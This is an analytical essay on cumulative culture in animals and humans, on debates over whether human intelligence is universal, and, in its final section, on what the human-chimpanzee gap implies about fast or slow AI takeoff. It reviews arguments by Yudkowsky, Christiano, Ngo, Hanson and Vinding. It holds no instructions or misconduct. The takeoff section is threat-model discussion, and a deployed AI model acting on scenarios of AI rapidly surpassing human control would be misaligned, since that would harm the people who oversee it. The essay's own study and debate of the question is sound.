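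The settings that best matched real pigeons differed from those that produced the most improvement, so the simulation does not capture everything pigeons do. It still shows that a behaviour can improve over generations even if no animal notices the improvement or means to pass it on.

Humpback whales seem to accumulate changes in their songs too. Off eastern Australia, all the males sing much the same song, which changes gradually from year to year. Every few years they abandon it for a new one from the west. In 2018, Jenny Allen and colleagues reported on 13 consecutive years of recordings. They found that songs became more complex as they changed, but that each new song was simpler than the one it replaced. They suggested there may be a limit to how much new material whales can learn from each other.

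### Cumulative or open-ended?

Evidence like this led Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, to reject the usual view that accumulation sets human culture apart. They compared human culture with animal cultures, with epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit chemical changes that affect how genes work, and with parental effects, such as the influence of a mother's condition on her young. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans, and that human culture differs because the range of things it can produce is open-ended.

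Leafcutter ants are weaker support for their view than the pigeons and whales. *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), an account of the work from Morgan's employer, Arizona State University, uses the ants as an example. A young queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to found a new colony, and over millions of years the farmed fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. But those changes accumulated in the fungus's genes rather than in anything the ants learned.

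Morgan suggests that animals' cultures stop developing because animals cannot easily imagine long sequences or sub-goals. In his example, making his children's breakfast involves gathering the equipment, cooking the ingredients and serving the food, and each of these has steps of its own. People can nest tasks inside one another in this way, so there is almost no limit to the procedures they can learn. If he is right, human and animal cultures differ because human and animal minds differ, but it would still be unclear whether humans gained a new mental component or only enough memory to hold longer plans.

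The claim that animal cultures have limits also needs evidence. In some cases the evidence is that the task itself limits improvement, since a pigeon can't do better than a straight line home. Single human tools have limits too, and a dinner fork can only get so good. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) report a distinction between getting better at exploiting one natural phenomenon, as pigeons do with a route, and recruiting new ones, as people did when they used fire to make pottery and then metal. An open-ended culture would have to keep recruiting new phenomena.

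A long period without change is weaker evidence of a limit. Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, and perhaps for millions, without developing anything like a bow. Limited minds would explain this, but so would small, scattered groups. Henrich reports that, in a comparison of orangutan and chimpanzee groups, those with more opportunities to associate beyond close kin had larger cultural repertoires. Tasmanians had fully human minds, and on his account they still went thousands of years without recovering what they had lost. A culture can therefore stop growing for reasons other than its members' mental abilities.

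An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could teach chimpanzees increasingly long procedures and find the longest one that survives as it passes from group to group. They could then repeat the test with larger groups, more contact between them and more time. If the longest surviving procedure kept getting longer, the limit would lie in the population. If it stopped at the same length whatever they changed, the limit would more likely lie in the animals. To test Morgan's suggestion about sub-goals, researchers could compare a simple sequence with a procedure that has the same number of steps but includes a nested task. If the animals learned only the simple sequence, that would support his suggestion.

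No experiment could show that human culture has no limit, because any record of it is finite. At most, we can say that it has kept producing new kinds of things for as long as the record runs, so it matters when this began.

### The archaeological record

Human ancestors' brains grew slowly compared with the pace of cultural change, apparently without a single leap. More than three million years ago, *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus* had roughly 900 by about a million years ago, and people today have about 1,350. In 2024 Thomas Püschel and colleagues reported that, relative to body size, most of the increase happened gradually within species rather than in jumps from one species to the next, and that the increase was faster in later species.

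The tools changed in a different pattern:

| Date (years ago) | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | The oldest known stone tools |
| 600,000 | Stone tools become more complex than researchers would expect without cumulative culture |
| 600,000 or earlier | Toolmakers can explain techniques to learners, perhaps with gestures and speech |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | Proposed tipping point for modern language |
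| 89,000 | Barbed bone points in Africa |
| After 45,000 | Symbolic objects become much more common |

The second row comes from Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault, who measured the complexity of toolmaking across the whole period. They used the tools of other primates and toolmaking experiments to estimate what toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. Tools clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago. Our species appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, so the first people who depended on cumulative culture were probably not *Homo sapiens*.

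The dates in the next two rows come from Colagè and d'Errico's study of 103 cultural traits from the Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age. For each trait, they considered how close a learner had to be to an expert, how often the two had to meet, and who had to teach whom to pass it on. They concluded that people had effective ways to explain things at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was a "crucial tipping point" for modern language. The two studies agree on 600,000 years, but they rely on much the same archaeological record, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

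The date for language is the least secure, because speech leaves no direct trace. Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that modern archaeologists, who did not grow up making stone tools, may misjudge how hard a technique was to learn. Archaeologists can infer from a tool that its makers needed some way to explain it, but not what their grammar was like. The proposed range of dates is consistent with both a single mutation that gave humans recursion and slow improvement in an older form of speech.

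*Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* states that many supposedly modern features of human behavior are older than researchers had suspected. It also states that the idea that a mutation about 50,000 years ago suddenly gave people modern minds "is no longer accepted". Such a mutation would have explained the art and fine tools that appear in Europe around then. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued that the supposedly modern features appeared in Africa much earlier, at different times and in different places, and so did not arrive as one package.

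The late increase in symbolic objects still needs an explanation. Older objects have had longer to decay, so a steady output could look like a recent surge. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study that tested this and concluded that the surge after 45,000 years ago was real. They also cite work showing that some present-day African foragers leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour because they move often and use perishable materials. So if an early site has no ornaments, we can infer little about the minds of the people who lived there. For the same reason, each date in the table is only the latest by which an ability had begun.

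Population growth is the main alternative to a mutation. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas proposed in 2009 that modern behaviour appeared in each region once its population was dense enough, through a mechanism like the one in Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues tested the idea against newer genetic estimates. They found that modern behaviour appeared in Africa while the population was shrinking, from 90,000 to 75,000 years ago, and in Europe when the population there was at a historic low. Estimates of ancient populations are uncertain, and the two sets of genetic data disagree. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what caused the late surge.

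How fast the change seems depends on the timescale. The 45,000 years since the surge make up the last 1.4% of the toolmaking record, which makes the change look sudden and has encouraged some people to expect sudden changes in AI. But 45,000 years is also about 1,800 generations, and most people in any one generation would have noticed little change. Culture could also accelerate without crossing a threshold, because better tools can feed more people and a larger population can support better tools, so the two could speed each other up smoothly. To show a threshold, researchers would need evidence that accumulation was absent or static before a certain point, but the record from 600,000 to 45,000 years ago shows scattered growth.

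### Extinct relatives

The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf attributes part of the gap between humans and other animals to the extinction of our close relatives. About 60,000 years ago, Neanderthals still lived in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans further east, and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores. Suddendorf adds that the gap will widen again if the great apes become extinct, even if humans do not change.

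Neanderthals are the most useful of these relatives for judging whether there was a threshold. Their brains were as large as ours, and they interbred with modern humans, yet in many places they made a narrower range of tools. If that was because their minds differed from ours, a threshold in mechanism may have separated two very similar species. Henrich suggests instead that Neanderthals may have lived in smaller or less connected groups, which could have kept their technology simpler even if they were just as intelligent. Researchers can't test Neanderthals' minds directly, so they have to infer which explanation is right from ancient DNA, bones and tools.

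## Is human intelligence universal or specialised?

Human culture may be open-ended because of an ability that every human mind has. The physicist David Deutsch believes that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, general intelligence has a sharp threshold, because a mind either has this ability or lacks it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, by contrast, believes that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. Both sides appeal to theorems about computing or learning, but these theorems are not enough to prove either view.

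### Turing-completeness

Deutsch's argument starts from a discovery about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless paper tape, one square at a time, by looking up each step in a fixed table. He showed that one machine of this type can imitate any other, step by step, if its tape holds the other machine's table and input.

A system is Turing-complete if it could imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory. An ordinary laptop qualifies, and so does a person with a pencil and unlimited paper, since anyone who can read, write and look things up in a table can follow the steps. In an interview that Naval (2024) published as *The Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch says that aliens might have computers with more speed or memory than ours, but not computers that can compute anything ours can't.

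Turing-completeness takes very little machinery. Picture a row of cells, each black or white, that all change at the same moment according to two rules:

- A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black.
- A black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black.

All other cells stay as they are. Matthew Cook proved that this system, known as Rule 110, is Turing-complete, so it can carry out any computation given the right starting row.

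If a chimpanzee learned to apply these two rules to a row of counters, the chimpanzee and counters together would be Turing-complete. We wouldn't expect the chimpanzee to be able to do algebra as a result, because the hard part is choosing the starting row. A laptop running a chess engine is also Turing-complete, but the engine can only play chess. Turing-completeness therefore can't distinguish narrow systems from general ones.

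### Universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", subject only to limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a newsletter essay, quotes his view that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers".

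Deutsch thinks universality tends to arrive in a jump. *Reach*, a page of notes on his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, defines the jump as a sudden large increase in what a gradually improving system can do, which makes it universal in some domain. For example, Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. The notes describe DNA as the first universal system, because all organisms on Earth use the same alphabet of chemical bases. Fourmilab's review of the book describes the emergence of the human brain as a "phase transition". This would be a threshold in what the brain could do, reached through gradual improvement.

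Deutsch thinks the jump came long before cities or mathematics. He argues that people who lived before modern humans could not have copied skills such as making clothes and campfires without understanding what each step was for. But if they could already create explanations, he has to explain why they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests that cultures survived by passing on their traditions exactly, and so trained children to fear anything new.

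Archaeologists have no direct evidence of such training. The slow progress could instead be due to small, scattered groups, or to how little people gained by improving a skill that others then copied. Deutsch's explanation also makes his theory harder to test, because he can attribute any period without new ideas to suppression rather than to a limit on what people could think.

### Computing, learning and explaining

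Arguments for human universality often run together three claims:

- **Universal computation:** a person with a pencil, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out any computation.
- **Universal learning:** a person can learn any pattern or task, given enough experience.
- **Universal explanation:** a person can come to understand anything that has an explanation.

Universal computation is possible, but it does not imply universal learning. Suppose a learner predicts each digit in a stream of 0s and 1s before it appears. If the learner works by computation, an engineer could in principle build a second machine that runs a copy of the learner and always outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts. The resulting stream follows a definite rule, yet the learner gets every digit wrong. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects results of this kind, which do not depend on how likely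 each stream is.

If human thinking is computation, as Deutsch assumes, then this argument applies to people too. For each person there would then be some rule-governed stream that they would never learn to predict by watching it. Such streams are extremely contrived, and a different learner might find a given stream easy to predict. They rule out universal learning in the strict sense, but not learning that works very widely in practice.

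Universal computation doesn't imply universal explanation either, as one of Deutsch's own examples shows. In the interview he describes an arrangement of dominoes in which one domino stays standing because of a fact about prime numbers. Someone could work through every collision and correctly predict this without understanding anything about prime numbers. In the same way, a person who worked through an alien's thoughts with pencil and paper might reach the alien's conclusions without understanding them.

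Deutsch could reply that a brain with enough extra memory might run the alien's program as its own thinking. But a laptop with enough memory could run it too, and Deutsch does not believe that today's computers understand anything. In *Creative blocks*, an essay republished by the Oxford Martin School, he infers from universal computation that artificial general intelligence must be possible, but maintains that the field has made no progress towards it. He can hold both views only if a general mind needs something more than a universal computer. In the same essay, he describes what sets human brains apart as "qualitatively different from all other functionalities".

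He identifies the extra ingredient as creativity, the ability to guess new explanations and then criticise them, and accepts that nobody knows how it works. He uses creativity to distinguish general thinkers from chess engines. He says every advance in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from restricting the search more tightly to moves likely to win. A general thinker could also decide to play for an amusing position, invent a different game or refuse to play at all.

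The claim that people could explain everything needs its own evidence. The best evidence is the range of things they have explained, from atoms to galaxies, even though explaining these didn't help their ancestors find food. But this record is finite, so it can't prove the claim. An unsolved problem couldn't refute it either, since somebody might solve the problem later.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

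People who think human intelligence is specialised rely on a different piece of mathematics. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of searching for solutions does better than any other. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂:

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂), summed over every possible problem *f*

Here *m* is the number of solutions the method has tried and *d* is the series of scores it got. The left side adds up the probability that *a*₁ gets those scores on each problem, and the right side does the same for *a*₂. If one method does better on some problems, it must do worse on others, and the differences cancel out.

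Weather forecasting shows the same effect in learning. Suppose each day is either dry (D) or wet (W), and two forecasters see the weather on two days and predict it for the third. One always predicts the same weather as on the second day, and the other always predicts the opposite.

| Three days | Which forecaster is right | Weight if all sequences count equally | Weight in a steadier climate |
|---|---|---|---|
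| DDD | same | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| DDW | opposite | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| DWD | opposite | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| DWW | same | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| WDD | same | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| WDW | opposite | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| WWD | opposite | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| WWW | same | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If every sequence counts equally, each forecaster is right half the time, and no forecaster could do better. In the steadier climate, where three days of unchanged weather are more common, the "same" forecaster is right two-thirds of the time and the "opposite" forecaster one-third.

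The theorem holds only because it gives every possible problem the same weight. Most possible problems have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses, so there is nothing in them to learn. Chollet points out that the problems in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible ones, because its laws of physics make it a specialised environment. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answers the theorem similarly, by requiring intelligence to work only in worlds with regularities. The theorem shows that every learner has to make assumptions and that its success depends on how well they fit, but it therefore does not show that a very general learner is impossible in our world.

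### Legg and Hutter's measure

If problems should not count equally, somebody has to choose the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and give simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ that a computer could simulate

π is the agent, and *V* is the total reward it can expect in an environment such as a game or a maze, up to a maximum of 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

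The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that also fits these numbers but continues with 58. They argue that we prefer 10 because its rule is simpler.

On this scale Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it does well in only one environment, which has little weight. A crude program that only tracks which action has produced the most reward in each situation would score higher. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it because no program can compute *K* in general. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would fall. They describe the brain as "quite specialised" for processing information from the human senses and wonder whether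 some learning algorithms might score as well as humans.

They answer the no-free-lunch theorem by pointing out that they do not weight environments equally. They concede that a similar theorem might limit agents that a computer can run, though they knew of none. A stream built to defeat a particular learner is a limit of this sort, but it may lower the learner's score on their scale only slightly, because describing the stream usually requires describing the learner too.

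The choice of weights is easier to criticise. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for it. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But a change of 10 bits could alter an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. It is also hard to build a test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach the true score in the limit.

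Legg and Hutter's definition shows that someone can take universality seriously without believing in a threshold. Their scale runs from random behaviour to AIXI, and there is no point on it where an agent becomes general.

### Chollet's limited generality

Chollet rejects a single scale of intelligence for all possible minds. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills within a particular "scope of tasks", taking into account how much the new tasks differ from what the system has seen. Under this definition, asking how intelligent a system is makes sense only if we specify the range of tasks.

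He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna but can also climb Everest and play basketball, so they are general in a sense. Yet they can't survive unaided on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe. Chollet argues that minds follow the same pattern and lists some of their limits:

- Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes more working memory than people have.
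- People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point.
- People navigate well in two dimensions and less well in three, and are effectively unable to do it in four.

He concludes that general intelligence is "a spectrum" rather than a property that a system either has or lacks. He also grants that humans can do far more than evolution prepared them for, and that machines might one day have a broader scope than humans.

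Chollet also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that people learn quickly because they are born with useful assumptions about objects, goals and small numbers. But, like Cantlon and Piantadosi, he thinks humans largely share these assumptions with other primates. If so, these assumptions help to explain why humans and apes can both learn about the physical world, but not why humans learn so much more.

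### LeCun, Hassabis and the chess champion

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued about this publicly. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion. His main example was chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

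Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, but argued that a general system's architecture can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. He was also more struck that humans invented chess than that they play it imperfectly, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

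Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Ordinary computers play far better than any human can, so chess at that level isn't computationally hard.

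The chess argument is sound about how well humans play chess, but it provides little evidence about how many things they can learn. A person who plays badly by a computer's standards may also have learned to drive, cook and speak three languages. The example counts against generality only if a general mind has to be excellent at everything, which few defenders of human generality believe.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task. They add that a system which divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. But the energy argument assumes that each task needs its own share. Learning to read helps with law, medicine and cooking, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks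 share structure. Their example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence for the weaker claim that a specialist will usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.

They reply to Hassabis that it doesn't matter whether brains are approximately Turing-complete, because people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. At one step per second, a person would need about 32 billion years to complete a billion billion steps, which the fastest supercomputers can do in about a second. Saying that humans can compute anything "given enough time" is therefore misleading in an argument about what humans can do.

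The "tiny fraction" argument is less persuasive, because it doesn't distinguish humans from anything else. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or more than 10³⁰⁸, that take ten yes-or-no facts and return a yes or a no. No physical device could store more than a negligible share of them, so by this count a human, a pocket calculator and the adaptable system that Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to build are all almost equally specialised.

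The two sides agree on more than their language suggests, and part of their dispute is over the word "general". Hassabis accepts that real minds specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues write that humans have "an incredible ability to adapt and specialize", and they propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, although Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling it general.

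The remaining disagreement is about how far human adaptability extends. Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to "the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Taken literally, that would exclude algebra and flying aircraft, which people do learn. If the range also includes every task that draws on abilities that evolved for something else, it is hard to name a task people can learn that falls outside it. Chollet's examples are more useful because they identify particular tasks that people fail at and suggest why.

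People can get round many of these limits with tools. Chollet accepts that writing, machines and other people make humans more general, but he thinks the gain is incremental and falls short of universality. Chess is evidence for both views. People overcame the limits LeCun describes when they wrote programs to search the moves for them, but their own memory did not improve, and a grandmaster playing unaided still loses to a computer.

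## What have AI researchers inferred from the gap between humans and chimpanzees?

LeCun, Hassabis and Deutsch disagree about how far human abilities extend. Researchers who worry about advanced AI have argued more about how quickly those abilities appeared, because they hope the answer will show whether machines will overtake people suddenly or gradually. They use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last hours or months, while a slow one would last years, with each system only a little better than the one before.

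The debate became well known in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about it on a blog. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry, which changed the world through many inventions over a long time. Yudkowsky compared it to the arrival of humans.

### The argument for an abrupt rise

Human brains are only three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection had only a few million years to produce the difference. Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

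1. The brains of human ancestors changed only a little after the split.
2. That change made humans vastly more capable in many domains at once.
3. So, among the possible designs for a mind, there are places where a small change in design produces a huge gain in ability.
4. AI developers are also searching among possible designs, so one of their small changes could produce a similar gain.

Yudkowsky debated the third step in writing with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a slower takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear power plant. Building one takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection can't have provided a separate ability for each. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people were good enough for all three. He concluded that selection must have found something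 that works across many subjects, and that it did so by adding relatively few genes to an ape, so a small change can produce a large gain in capability.

Scott Alexander restated the argument with numbers in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but that the first increase produced only a somewhat cleverer monkey while the second produced a species that builds spaceships. By Herculano-Houzel's counts, the second increase was only about threefold, which strengthens the contrast.

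Alexander also compared the timescales. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI research, which he dated from 1955, is about one year. If AI followed the same schedule, a machine as capable as a human would arrive about a year after one as capable as a chimpanzee. He called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and nobody has given a reason why the two histories should be proportional.

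Yudkowsky and Nate Soares open their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the human case, in a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power". According to *Resources for Chapter 1*, part of the book's online supplement, the chapter also covers whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart anything can get. The chimpanzee comparison bears on both questions, because if a modest change to an ape's brain made such a large difference, there is little reason to assume that humans are close to the limit.

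The first two steps of the argument are open to doubt. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Most of these differences probably have no effect, but nobody knows how many shaped the brain, so nobody knows how small the change was. The second step measures human achievements such as nuclear plants, which are less than a century old. People with brains like ours lived for most of their history without farming or writing. Yudkowsky accepts that later advances needed no new brain machinery and treats this as evidence of how general the machinery already was. But it also means that much of the abrupt rise came long after the change in the brain.

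### What was evolution selecting for?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano wrote that he expected somebody to build a slightly worse AI that changes the world nearly as much before anybody builds an extremely capable one. On this basis, he predicted that the world economy, which now doubles in size about every 25 years, will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

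Humans look like a counterexample, since no other living ape has achieved even a tenth of what people have. Christiano replied that chimpanzees did not evolve to be good at the things that make humans powerful. A chimpanzee's success has little to do with technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so we should not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at all three. Selection neglected these changes for two reasons:

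- It favours traits that help now, and can't favour a trait because it will be valuable to distant descendants.
- It acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though their group gains a great deal.

Once changed conditions made such abilities useful, progress was fast because all the easy improvements were still available. Christiano claims that, in general, an optimisation process steadily improves the quantity it optimises, while other quantities can jump. Engineers select for useful ability throughout, so he expects the usefulness of AI systems to rise steadily.

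Alexander illustrates this with a company that designs better and better products but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The jump depends on the company having neglected sales for years, which a profit-seeking company would be unlikely to do.

Yudkowsky agreed that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, and thought it very plausible that the first general AI systems would have simpler brains than chimpanzees. But he called the rest of the case for smooth progress an argument from ignorance. The differences between evolution and engineering mean AI progress might be smooth, but they give no positive reason to expect that it will be. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change did turn an ape into a human, and somebody could find its equivalent.

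He also denied that something with 95% of the technology usually has even 10% of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions, and no monkey drives a car with ten times the human accident rate. One of his examples comes from nuclear physics. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor *k* is the ratio of one generation to the one before:

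neutrons after *n* generations = starting number × *k*ⁿ

With *k* = 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations, while with *k* = 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in *k* determines whether the reaction dies out or grows exponentially. Henrich's model of skills has a similar tipping point.

The example shows that smooth changes in design can have abrupt effects, which Christiano's principle allows in some cases, but it doesn't show that intelligence works this way. To show that, Yudkowsky needs either the human case, which Christiano explains differently, or an account of how AI would improve itself. Christiano convinced Alexander not to give the chimpanzee comparison much weight, though Alexander noticed that Yudkowsky kept returning to it.

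*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a response to Christiano's essay, argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is still some evidence that AI could improve abruptly. It treats possible designs as points on a landscape, where height represents intelligence. Evolution moves in small steps, so if intelligence rose fast, the landscape must contain a cliff. A process that looks for the steepest way up is more likely to meet cliffs than one that wanders, so engineers who aim directly at intelligence should find them sooner.

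A commenter objected that evolution may not have consistently favored intelligence until quite recently, in which case we can infer little from the history either way. Whether the change was "fast" also depends on the timescale. Seven million years is short in the history of animals, but it is about 300,000 generations, so a change that looks abrupt over that history could still have been gradual from one generation to the next. The fossil record of brain size fits gradual change better than a sudden jump.

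### Would engineers overlook something simple?

Christiano's reply holds only if simple changes could have made apes much better at culture, and if engineers are unlikely to miss similar changes in AI. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo put his confidence in the first claim at 50% and in the second at 30%, but stressed that both were hard to make precise.

On the first question, he considered three explanations of why chimpanzees lack anything like human culture:

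| Explanation | Ngo's credence that it matters most | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skills such as language and teaching are of little use to a species without stronger general and social abilities | 40% | An abrupt rise, once the other abilities are good enough |
| The skills would have been useful, but selection did not favour them | 45% | A steady rise, as Christiano expects |
| The skills are too complex for a species without those stronger abilities to evolve | 15% | An abrupt rise, once the other abilities are in place |

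Ngo gave the first and third explanations a combined 55%, so he leaned slightly against Christiano's account of the past. He supported the first with Lewis and Laland's result that a small gain in copying accuracy makes a skill last much longer. On the second, he noted that language is no use to a lone speaker and that listeners may be deceived or may never return the favour. But chimpanzees do help one another in other ways, so these obstacles can't have been impossible to overcome. He still gave the second explanation the most weight, because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

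His doubts about engineers were greater. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about their limitations, and neural networks now underlie nearly all advanced AI. Ngo suspected that nobody who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much they could gain from culture. He gave three reasons why such oversights could have larger effects in AI than in most technologies:

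- **Computing power keeps growing.** If a good idea is worth more when researchers have more computing power, an idea that they find late will produce a bigger jump than it would have produced earlier.
- **Researchers do not design networks in detail.** A training process sets the weights, and nobody understands them well, so researchers can easily miss an important principle.
- **Researchers may be unable to aim at what they want.** They train on what they can measure and hope that the skills carry over, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict text. The ability they care about may then improve as irregularly as human intelligence did.

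The third reason weakens Christiano's reply the most, because he assumes that engineers select for useful ability. If they select for a proxy instead, the contrast with evolution becomes one of degree. Christiano answered that the AI field as a whole has not behaved like this, even if single training runs have. Ngo thinks that could change as systems become more complex. He also noted that progress is smoother when people can fill the gaps in what an AI system does, because a system with serious weaknesses can still be useful, whereas an animal with a serious weakness dies.

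The discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* showed some confusion about the word "useful". Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought it misleading to describe evolution as a poor optimiser that missed an opportunity. He preferred to say that evolution was not selecting for early forms of culture or intelligence, and that human engineers will be. He gave the example of a monkey with a mutation that gives it a little culture. If the mutation doesn't lead the monkey to have more children, selection has overlooked nothing, because the trait wasn't useful to the animal that had it.

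A reply under the heading *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* said that such changes obviously exist, since humans evolved. The important question is whether engineers would fail to find their equivalents. This makes Ngo's first question less important, but his second still matters, because engineers who want an ability can overlook the way to get it.

A commenter in the same discussion questioned whether more accurate copying would cause an abrupt rise. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so each skill may become teachable at a different level of accuracy, and a species that gradually improved at copying would gain skills one by one. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive, but thought accuracy would matter more where some skills depend on others.

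### Was the human advance cultural?

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson disputes the premise that better individual brains explain the gap. He argues that the decisive human advance was cumulative culture, which can grow while brains stay the same.

If better brains separated humans from chimpanzees, one laboratory with a better AI design could leave everybody else behind. That would be harder if shared knowledge made the difference, because the laboratory would be competing with the combined discoveries of the rest of the world, which it also depends on. In *Fund UberTool?*, his opening post in the 2008 debate, Hanson described tools that help improve other tools, in cycles that sometimes become unusually productive. He wrote that such "storms" of improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three major ones in human history.

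The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), makes a related case against expecting the gap between AI and humans to resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that two steps separate humans from chimpanzees: we went from no symbolic language to language that can express a theory of physics, and from no cumulative technology to technology that improves with every generation. Because each step went from having none of an ability to having some, it can't be repeated. A future machine might predict the motion of the planets slightly better than we do, but it can't repeat the move from no physics to some.

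Vinding adds that both steps happened gradually and mostly after modern humans appeared, through what people passed on to one another. He argues that the chimpanzee comparison leads people to expect too much from improving a single machine.

Vinding questions the idea that the differences in intelligence among humans are small compared with the room above them. In chess, beginners are rated about 300, and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. By these figures, the distance from a beginner to the champion is more than three times the distance from the champion to perfection. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion. Vinding concedes that chess is one limited game. Chess also has a best possible move in every position, and it is far from clear that science or engineering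 has a comparable ceiling within reach.

His argument has two further problems. Pigeons and humpback whales seem to accumulate improvements or changes over generations, so humans may not have started from zero. More importantly, even if one step cannot be repeated, there may be others. Minds that could copy themselves exactly, or merge what a million copies had learned, might take a step that has no precedent in human history. No one knows whether this would matter as much as culture did, and humans may be badly placed to judge.

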